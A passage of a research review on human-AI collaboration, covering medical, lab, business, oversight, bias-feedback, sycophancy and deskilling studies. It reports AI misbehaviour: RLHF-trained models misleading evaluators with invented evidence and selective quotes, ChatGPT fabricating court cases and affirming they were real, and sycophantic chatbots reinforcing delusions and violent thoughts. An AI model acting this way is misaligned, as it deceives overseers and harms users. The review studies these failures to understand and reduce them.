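| Model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation with the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 percentage points disappeared before a relevant condition reached the participant, and at least another 34 disappeared afterwards.

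Poor questions explain part of the first loss. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant began with only part of the necessary information. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

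The second loss occurs when participants interpret the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. If they had chosen the same number of suggestions at random, roughly 41% of participants would still have listed a relevant condition, assuming that each conversation with any relevant suggestions had only one.

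Comparing the participants with the models alone is somewhat unfair, because the models received a complete description written by doctors, which no real patient could provide. A doctor would interview the patient to find out which symptoms matter, and Bean and colleagues argue that medical chatbots need the same skill. The participants were also acting out a written case, so the study cannot show how people behave when frightened or in pain.

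However, simulated patients are not a good substitute for real users. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, it chose the right course of action in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%. Its scores on the scenarios poorly predicted where real people would struggle.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how operators perform when they must also carry out the system's answers by hand. Over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Biosecurity researchers worry that chatbots could help people learn and misuse such skills. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to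 use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI tools.

Four of the 77 participants with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the chatbots could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

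The interval is wide because few people finished. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with chatbots and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its main result is weak evidence that chatbots don't help.

To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that chatbots multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit is most likely, but the model gives about a 15% probability that the chatbots had no benefit or did harm.

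Participants with chatbots also got further before failing. The share who reached a given step was higher with chatbots than without for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In growing human cells, 68.8% of those with chatbots succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The chatbot group also succeeded about six days sooner.

The chatbots gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but were much less helpful for assembling DNA. For that task, participants needed the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials, and the models often made mistakes in both. Participants with chatbots first requested materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or know what to ask next.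 This is plausible, but no trained biologists attempted the same tasks with chatbots, so we cannot tell from the trial how much expertise would have helped.

Participants may have struggled partly with the physical work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like. Heavier chatbot use did not predict success at growing cells, and 40% of participants with chatbot access never uploaded an image.

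Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with chatbots came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped. Failed experiments may have corrected the kind of overestimation that Fernandes and colleagues found among people who used a chatbot for logic questions.

### Business advice in Kenya

A wrong answer from a chatbot can leave a business owner worse off than no answer. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave about half of 640 Kenyan business owners a GPT-4 assistant that answered questions over WhatsApp. The other owners received a business guide, which they hardly used. For two months, the researchers surveyed both groups about revenue and profits.

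The assistant had no detectable average effect on business performance. But among owners whose businesses had performed above the median beforehand, it improved performance by about 15%. Among the rest, it reduced performance by about 8%, or nearly 10% in the later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The loss is statistically clearer than the gain, whose confidence interval includes zero.

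Weaker owners did not seem to ask worse questions. They sent about as many messages as stronger owners, on much the same topics. The researchers trained a program to tell the two groups apart by their messages, but it was right only 49% of the time, no better than guessing. It did equally badly with the assistant's replies. Both groups received roughly two dozen suggestions on average, so the difference probably arose when they chose which ones to follow.

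Stronger owners described specific changes, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in a cyber cafe. Weaker owners turned more often to discounts and advertising. About 51% of weaker owners with the assistant mentioned one of these, compared with 39% in the control group. Both cost money, and they reduce profits if they don't bring in enough new sales.

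Suppose that two of a chatbot's five suggestions would each raise a business owner's profits by 10% and the other three would each lower them by 10%. An owner who follows one at random loses 2% on average, while an owner who picks a good one 80% of the time gains 6%. The first owner would do better to ignore the suggestions, even though the second benefits from the same list.

The explanation for the loss is less certain than the loss. The researchers searched the texts for reasons only after seeing the results, and an earlier draft by Otis and colleagues had attributed the loss to weaker owners seeking help with harder problems. The stronger owners may also have had more money to carry out good ideas. Two months may be too short to judge advertising, which costs money at once but can bring in customers later. "Weaker" here means only below the median. The typical owner in the study had a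 college degree but had been in business for just a year.

### Non-experts who outperformed their assistant

Unskilled people can also get more out of an unreliable chatbot than it gives when asked directly. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) studied whether people could supervise a system that knew more than they did. They hired people to answer four-option multiple-choice questions, first with a chatbot and then, on different questions, without help. One set of questions came from academic and professional exams, and the other was about stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult.

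| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot alone, with its best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, the person and the chatbot together did much better than either did alone, even when the chatbot reasoned before answering. They achieved this synergy even though each got more than 40% of the questions wrong when asked directly.

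The gain on the exam questions seems too large to come only from choosing between the person's initial answer and the chatbot's. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 33% of the questions and exactly one would be right on 49%. To reach 75.4% by choosing, the pair would have to pick the right answer in 87% of the cases where only one was right. More likely, the conversations also produced right answers that neither had at the start.

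The participants described in their notes how they did this. They asked for individual facts and definitions before asking for an answer. They put each option to the chatbot as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between, and looked for contradictions. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic. For the stories, they asked for a supporting quotation and then searched the text for it. The chatbot also accepted corrections too readily, so it sometimes went along with a participant's misunderstanding.

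The final results included only four participants per task. The researchers excluded one other participant from each task because the two scored 84% and 89% without help, far above the others and the chatbot. Excluding them kept the focus on people who needed help but made it harder to see when assistance fails. Participants learned the right answer after each question, which real operators usually don't. This feedback probably matters less than it seems, since average accuracy with the chatbot rose by only 0.7% between the first and second halves.

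Bean and colleagues used newer models and had much worse results, but their task required more of the person asking. An exam question already contains the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, while a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention and may not know the possible answers. Bowman's participants also had 100 questions to develop a method on, and nobody in the medical study worked on more than two scenarios.

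### Training on human approval

Careful questioning is harder when a system's wrong answers are convincing. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, this training can reward answers that only look right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They trained the question-answering model in two ways, once on ratings of similar answers and once on ratings of chatbots in general. They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training. For each question, evaluators saw the model's answer and argument and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right.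 For each program, they had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and they could run it.

| Effect of the training | Questions, ratings of similar answers | Questions, general chatbot ratings | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of outputs approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

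The models' actual accuracy barely improved. In the first column, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing. Those who judged the answers were experienced readers, and those who judged the programs were experienced in Python.

After training, the question-answering model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. It also quoted real passages selectively, which could mislead even an evaluator who checked the quotation. The programming model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the few simple tests evaluators tried. To imitate how people check programs, the researchers had rewarded that model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which makes this result less surprising.

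When the researchers instead rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. The harm therefore came from what the training rewarded, and a developer who can measure correctness can avoid much of it. The exact percentages may not apply to commercial chatbots, because both models had only about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 52 billion for the model in Bowman's experiment.

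Bowman's chatbot had also been trained on human feedback, yet people used it well. They could ask it further questions, whereas Wen's evaluators could only accept or reject a finished argument. Bowman's participants still sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible.

### Customer support, where novices gained most

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found the reverse of the Kenyan result. The study followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality, while the most skilled became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. An earlier version of the study (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) put the gain for novices and low-skilled workers at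 34%.

The assistant made most of the four stages easier. It suggested replies during customer conversations, so workers didn't have to work out what to ask it. The customer's next message often showed whether the suggestion had worked. The researchers also found suggestive evidence that the assistant spread the practices of the company's best workers, which would explain why those workers had little to gain. There is some evidence that workers learned from the assistant, so they may keep some of the benefit when they aren't using it.

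Problems resolved per hour partly measures speed, and faster conversations don't always produce better solutions. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that an AI assistant shortened conversations and raised customers' ratings but did not reduce the number of customers who came back within three days, which suggests that their problems were no more likely to stay solved. The assistant also disrupted the work of the best performers.

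### What separates gains from losses

| Task | How the problem reached the machine | How the operator could check the answer | Comparison group | Result for weak operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical scenarios | Participant chose which facts to give | Hardly at all | Search or own knowledge | No better at choosing what to do, worse at naming conditions |
| Laboratory work | Participant described the task | Results of the experiment | Internet | No clear difference, perhaps a modest gain |
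| Running a business | Owner described the business | Later sales | Printed advice | About 8% to 10% worse |
| Exam and story questions | Participant had a complete question | Further questions, or the text | No help | Better than either partner alone |
| Customer support | Customer's own messages | Customer's next message | No AI assistant | Large gains |

The two clear gains came from tasks where someone else had already stated the problem and the comparison group had no substitute for the assistant. In the medical and laboratory studies, participants without chatbots could search the internet, so a chatbot had to be much better to show a gain. Comparing with unaided people makes the gains look larger, but it doesn't explain the whole difference, because Bowman's pairs also beat the chatbot alone.

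Checking an answer helps only if the check can expose the error. Searching a story for a quotation shows whether the quotation is real, but not whether it misrepresents the story. Simple tests catch many faulty programs, but not those from a model that was rewarded in training for passing simple tests. Unskilled operators are especially likely to miss such errors, because they will probably think only of obvious checks.

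Some tasks also give more useful feedback than others. Customers respond within minutes, and their replies concern a particular suggestion. A shop's sales over two months reflect the season, the competition and every other change the owner made, so the owner can learn little from them about any single piece of advice. Even precise feedback may not be enough, because a novice can know that a result is wrong without knowing how to correct it. The laboratory participants could have the DNA they assembled sequenced within a day, but few completed that task.

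The source of the advice may explain much of the contrast between Kenya and customer support. The customer support suggestions drew on the company's best workers, who had already solved similar problems for the same customers, so following them without much judgement was fairly safe. GPT-4 had no comparable record for each Kenyan business. It offered several plausible ideas, and weaker owners appear to have chosen badly among them.

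The studies compared here differ in many ways at once. Only Wen and colleagues changed one of these factors on its own, by rewarding models for correctness instead of approval. A stronger test would give unskilled people the same chatbot for the same task and vary whether the chatbot asks for missing facts, or whether it offers one recommendation or five.

### Experiments with newer models

Most of the systems in these experiments are old by 2026 standards. The medical study used models from 2024, and the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of how much the best systems could help a novice. No known study has repeated either experiment with 2026 models.

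Better models would not necessarily solve the problem in the medical study. When given the full scenario, the models already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, so more medical knowledge could improve that result only slightly. A newer chatbot would have to get more information from the patient and make its main recommendation easier to recognise. Better knowledge could help more with choosing an action, which the models alone got right only 56% of the time.

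Newer products still make mistakes at the answering stage. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service from OpenAI, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and more care than necessary in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. The study used written cases rather than real users, so it did not measure any further errors people might make in asking questions or interpreting answers. Such mistakes could affect many people, since *CARE-Bench* also cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

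*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tests a newer way to help users ask a chatbot for what they need. Participants use Google's health app to prepare for a doctor's appointment. They first choose what they want help with, such as their relevant medical history or questions for the doctor, and then talk to an AI agent. All three groups use the agent and differ only in the instructions it receives. The study can therefore compare ways of conducting the conversation, but it cannot show whether patients prepare better with the agent than without it.

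## How errors grow over successive steps and repeated exchanges

When a person and an AI system keep working together, their errors can compound in three ways. An error at one step can carry into the next, as when a wrong figure in a spreadsheet ends up in a budget. When each learns from the other's output, a small error can grow as it passes between them. The operator may also lose skill by relying on the system, and then catch fewer of its errors.

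### Reviewing a chain of steps

Suppose a machine carries out a task in several steps, and the task succeeds only if every step is right. The machine errs at rate *e* per step. The operator reviews each step, corrects a share *c* of the machine's errors and spoils a share *s* of the steps that were right. A step then ends up right with probability

$$(1-e)(1-s) + e\,c.$$

Without review, that probability is 1 − *e*. Review adds *ec* and takes away (1 − *e*)*s*, so it helps only if

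$$\frac{c}{s} > \frac{1-e}{e}.$$

At an error rate of 10%, the ratio must exceed 9. This condition is similar to the break-even condition for a single disagreement, except that the operator must find the right answer as well as reject the wrong one. The consequences are larger in a long chain of steps.

| Who does the work | *c* | *s* | One step right | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
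| Machine alone | – | – | 90% | 35% |
| Machine and careful reviewer | 30% | 2% | 91.2% | 40% |
| Machine and careless reviewer | 10% | 5% | 86.5% | 23% |

The two reviewers differ by less than five percentage points on a single step but by about 16 points over ten. Even with the careful reviewer, the ten-step task fails 60% of the time. An operator who never made a correct step wrong would still have to correct about 90% of the machine's errors for ten-step tasks to succeed 90% of the time.

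These figures assume that the steps are independent, that the rates stay the same throughout, and that nobody discovers an error later.

Steps are rarely independent, because some tasks are harder from start to finish. Suppose the machine errs on 2% of steps in half of all tasks and on 18% in the other half, averaging 10%. Alone, it completes 82% of the easy tasks and 14% of the hard ones. That is 48% overall, compared with 35% if every step had a 10% chance of error. The careful reviewer raises success on the hard tasks to 22% but lowers it on the easy ones to 71%, so the overall rate falls to 46%. This reviewer's ratio of 15 is above the break-even of about 4.6 on hard tasks but below the 49 needed on easy ones. If the operator could recognise the hard tasks beforehand and review only those, 52% of all tasks would succeed.

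An error can also cause further errors, as when a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong tests. The further errors don't change the success rates above, since one wrong step is enough to fail the task, but they matter when a partly correct result has some value or when somebody has to find and undo all the damage.

Fixing errors later makes success more likely with or without a reviewer. If a final test exposes half of the remaining errors in time to fix them, the machine succeeds 60% of the time alone, 64% with the careful reviewer and 50% with the careless one. The break-even ratio stays at nine as long as the test exposes the reviewer's mistakes as often as the machine's. But people may not recheck a step that a colleague has changed. If the test exposes half of the machine's errors and none of the reviewer's, the break-even ratio doubles to 18, and even the careful reviewer lowers the success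 rate.

The operator's rates can also change during the work. If the careful reviewer's attention fades and *c* drops below 18% while *s* stays at 2%, review lowers the chance of success.

### How often people correct a machine

Data from *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) lets us calculate both rates for an easy task. Participants looked at pictures of simulated tissue made of dark and light cells, and decided whether each patient had an invented disease using a simple rule about which colour was more common. In one experiment, 100 people saw a recommendation from a supposed AI system with each of 60 pictures, and 99 people worked alone. The researchers made the system wrong on ten pictures, all with the same 40/60 mix of colours.

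People using the system corrected about 65% of its wrong recommendations and changed less than 1% of its right ones to wrong ones. Because the system was wrong on one picture in six, review would improve accuracy if the first rate was more than five times the second, and the actual ratio was many times higher than that. If each picture were one step in a chain of ten, the system alone would get all ten steps right about 16% of the time, compared with about 55% for a person and the system together.

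People working alone would succeed about 87% of the time. They misjudged 6% of the ten pictures that the system got wrong, compared with 35% for people who saw its recommendations. The *c*/*s* condition shows whether review improves on the machine but leaves open whether the operator needs the machine at all. Participants also corrected a smaller share of the system's errors in the second half of the session than in the first. Fatigue may have contributed, although people without the system showed no comparable decline.

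### A court filing with invented cases

In 2023, two lawyers submitted six non-existent court decisions generated by a chatbot to a federal judge in New York in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline. The judge described the sequence of events in his decision to penalise the lawyers.

A lawyer used ChatGPT to look for precedents that would keep a lawsuit against an airline alive. It produced decisions with plausible names and citations, and he cited them in a brief without finding the originals. A colleague signed and filed the brief without checking the citations. The airline's lawyers told the court they could not find several of the cases, and the judge ordered copies. The two lawyers kept the citations and filed texts of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered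 that they were. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

It took errors by both ChatGPT and the lawyers to put invented cases before the judge. ChatGPT made up the decisions, and neither lawyer looked them up. The second lawyer added no protection because he relied on the first, and asking ChatGPT about its own citations was not an independent check. The error did not spread further because the process left a chance to catch it. The airline's lawyers had every reason to check the citations and had not helped write the brief.

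### How a machine enlarges a small bias

An error can pass from one step to the next in a chain without growing, but in a feedback loop it can grow even if neither partner starts out with a large bias. Glickman and Sharot tested this in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024).

In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 judgements, and it labelled 65% of new groups as more sad. Another 50 people then judged groups of faces, saw the classifier's answer after each one and could change their own. Their share of "more sad" answers rose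 from 49.9% before working with the classifier to 61.4% in the last block of trials with it. These were the answers they gave before seeing the classifier's, so the increase did not come from copying its answer for the same group.

The classifier enlarged the bias because people's judgements were unreliable. Glickman and Sharot showed this by training it on labels of different quality.

| Labels used for training | Share of labels that were right | Bias in the labels | Bias of the trained classifier |
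|---|---|---|---|
| True answers with a few switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' judgements | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers, slightly more of them "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

If emotion labels are unrelated to the faces they describe, a program trained to predict the labels does best by always giving the more common one. When slightly more than half the labels are "sad", the program answers "sad" every time. This is a problem when both partners are weak, because an operator's random errors can lead the system to greatly amplify a small systematic error.

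The bias did not grow significantly when people took the classifier's place. One group saw the original judgements and then answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time on new faces, and a second group saw the first group's answers. The second group changed their answers in only 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for people who disagreed with the classifier. The researchers then switched the labels, presenting the classifier's answers as a person's and a person's as an AI system's. Bias grew in both cases, to about 55% "more sad", but less than when people knowingly worked with the classifier. The classifier's more biased answers and people's beliefs about AI therefore both seem to have contributed to the growth in bias.

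Feedback can also improve an operator's judgement. In another experiment, participants estimated what share of moving dots were travelling to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm shifted their estimates by a comparable amount, but participants thought it had influenced them less than the accurate one had, and operators who underestimate a machine's influence have little reason to guard against it.

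Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", but they tested only one round of feedback and did not train a second classifier on the judgements of people who had worked with the first. A second round would probably increase the bias, though their experiments can't show by how much or at what level it would stop. People can also correct themselves without help from a machine. In the original group, the share of "more sad" answers fell from 56.7% in the first block of trials to 51.9% in the rest.

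The researchers also tested ordinary AI output. When they asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed White men. After seeing such pictures, participants were more likely to pick a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager. Seeing abstract patterns had no such effect.

### Errors that remain after the machine has gone

People can keep a machine's bias after they stop using it. In the tissue experiment, Vicente and Matute later switched off the recommendations and had everyone judge 25 more pictures. People who had worked with the system still misjudged 18% of the pictures with the 40/60 mix, compared with 5% for people who had worked alone throughout. On the five pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which were new to them, they chose the answer matching the system's bias 2.9 times on average, compared with 2.2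 in the other group.

A further experiment with 197 people reversed the order for half of them. Those who began with the system misjudged 37% of the 40/60 pictures while using it and 33% after it was removed. Those who began alone misjudged only 7%, but this rose to 37% once they saw the recommendations, so practising alone first gave them no visible protection. Across both groups, 81% said they had noticed mistakes in the system's advice.

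People may have kept making errors because they needed time to start looking carefully again, or because they had learned a new rule from the system. The results for pictures with equal numbers of cells favour a learned rule, since inattention alone would not push people towards one particular answer. But participants had learned about the invented disease only minutes earlier, and they judged the last pictures straight after the system was switched off. A doctor with years of training might be harder to mislead or might recover sooner.

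*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 follow-up, cites a case study in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. The study's researchers believed the clinicians had intuitively guessed the model's criteria. The follow-up also reports that warning people about AI errors reduces the bias they acquire. Warnings may therefore do more good than practice, though noticing individual mistakes was clearly not enough in the tissue experiments.

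### Formal models of an agreeable chatbot

A chatbot can repeat a user's error back to them within a single conversation, without any retraining. The cause is usually suspected to be sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what the user says. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy could mislead even a perfectly logical user.

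In each round, the user states an opinion on a yes/no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The chatbot has two relevant facts and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while an agreeable one gives whichever reply best supports the user's stated opinion, even if it has to invent it. The user then revises her belief by the rules of probability, assuming the chatbot is impartial. Her next statement depends on this revised belief, so an agreeable chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones.

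Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, so each reply multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 1.5. If one answer gets twelve more supporting replies than the other, a user who started at 50% will be more than 99% confident of it. In simulated conversations of 100 rounds, about half of the users became this confident of the false answer when the chatbot always agreed with them and could invent facts. Even a chatbot that did this in 10% of its replies misled significantly more users than an impartial one.

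Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. When the user states the false opinion, at least one of the two facts supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), although only 40% of all facts do. A truthful chatbot that always chooses a supporting fact when there is one can make the false answer look better supported than the true one.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knew the chatbot might be agreeable and estimated how often it was. Far fewer of these users went wrong, but when 10% to 50% of the replies were agreeable, the risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the users could usually detect the pattern. Selectively chosen true statements misled them more than invented ones did, probably because selection is harder to detect.

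The model proves that a false belief can grow even when the user reasons correctly, apart from having a mistaken or uncertain view of the chatbot. It cannot show how often this happens, because Chandra and colleagues chose its numbers for illustration. They treat the ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist false beliefs. But that user can learn only from the chatbot, whereas a real person can ask a doctor, read a book or stop the conversation. A real person who reasons less well could therefore end up with more accurate beliefs than the ideal user.

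Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a related result for a chatbot that gives examples to fit the user's guess. Let *h* be any possible explanation, $d_0$ the evidence the user starts with and $d_1$ the chatbot's example. If the user's guess is drawn from her current beliefs, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h\mid d_0,d_1)\big] = p(h\mid d_0).$$

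Users as a group therefore get no closer to the truth. But a user who keeps offering the same guess keeps receiving examples that fit it, and so grows more confident. This is an extreme form of correlation neglect, because the seemingly new evidence comes from the user's own opinion.

### Testing the model with a number puzzle

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people, who had to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, stated their confidence and received another sequence from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but 2-4-6 also suggests narrower rules, such as numbers that increase by two.

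| Sequences that the chatbot gave | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on which to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Participants became more confident, although only about one in 17 found the rule. At least in the groups where the researchers controlled the choice of sequences, every sequence fitted the true rule, so the chatbot could mislead people without stating anything false.

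The contrast with random sequences is large, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot tailored its sequences to users' guesses. After 2-4-6, a sequence such as 8-10-12 is an obvious continuation whatever the user has guessed. People in the random group were also more likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating (16%, compared with 2% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed). And participants could not propose their own sequences, which is how people would normally test such a rule.

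### Conversations that reinforced false beliefs

Observed cases are far more serious than a number puzzle, but they are weaker evidence about causes. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him but kept spiralling, which the model of an informed user suggests can happen. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, documented almost 300 cases of people who became convinced of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots.

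*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them. A language model classified the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. More than 80% of the chatbot's messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

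In these logs, both partners contribute to the same false beliefs, but the study had no comparison group of ordinary users, so sycophancy might be nearly as common in conversations that do no harm. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience occurred more often in longer conversations, but as Moore and colleagues acknowledge, they could be either a cause or a result of heavy use.

Most of the chatbot messages came from GPT-4o. To test whether other models would respond differently, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 excerpts from 18 of these users' chats and had each model write the next reply. The original replies showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, 86% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model.

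That comparison exaggerates the progress, because the researchers had selected excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts, its rate was only 50%. The fall from 50% to 16% is a fairer measure, and it is still large. Other models did worse, with Grok 4.20 at about 70%.

Longer conversations weakened the models' safeguards. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30% of the time, and this rose to 41% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. The test may also miss part of the danger, because the researchers scored each new reply and then discarded it. It measures how a model responds to a user who is already deluded, but not whether a better reply would have changed what the user wrote next.

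Users may also prefer chatbots that mislead them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which agreeable replies made people less willing to repair conflicts with others, and more trusting of the chatbot and dependent on it. A developer who trains a model on users' approval could therefore unintentionally strengthen the loop.

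### Whether operators lose their skill

An operator who has learned a machine's bias makes errors that reflect that bias. Skill loss is more general, and would leave the operator worse at the task even if the machine had always been right. The main evidence for skill loss is a 2025 study of four Polish colonoscopy centres by Budzyń and colleagues. When working without AI, experienced doctors found fewer precancerous growths after their centres had introduced it than before.

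Sánchez describes a retrospective comparison of 1,443 examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before AI was introduced and 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding a growth were 0.69 times what they had been. The drop is too large to dismiss as chance, but seasonal changes or selection could explain it. Once AI was available, doctors may have used it for the patients they thought most likely to have growths, leaving fewer to find in the other examinations.

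A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
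|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more growths with AI. After the AI was removed, their odds of finding a growth were 1.03 times those at the start (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced doctors, the figure was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The analysis adjusted for which doctor did each examination, but not for differences between patients. Both intervals exclude a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller one.

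The trial did not directly replicate the Polish study. The Polish doctors did their unassisted examinations during a period when they used AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may have kept their skills because they never came to depend on the AI, which did not improve their detection rate. The outcomes also differed, since the Polish study counted confirmed precancerous growths and the Norwegian one counted growths that the doctor estimated to be above a certain size.

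Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary practice could have hidden a decline in unassisted detection. On average, about 17 months passed between their examinations in the first phase and those in the last, and they would normally have improved in that time. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues cite, likewise found no decline after AI was introduced, but it also cannot easily separate the effects of AI from those of experience.

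All three studies measured how well doctors find growths without AI. None measured whether doctors became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes while using it, the skill that determines *c* when an operator reviews a machine's work.

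## Teams with more than two members

A weak human-AI pair can seek outside help. For example, a mushroom picker who doubts an app could ask a neighbour or try a second app. If two equally accurate judges disagree on a yes/no question, adding a third creates a majority. Whether that majority does better than a single member depends on how accurate the members are and how many mistakes they share.

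### Majority votes among weak judges

Condorcet's jury theorem, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who proposed it, concerns an odd number *n* of voters who answer a yes/no question independently. If each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

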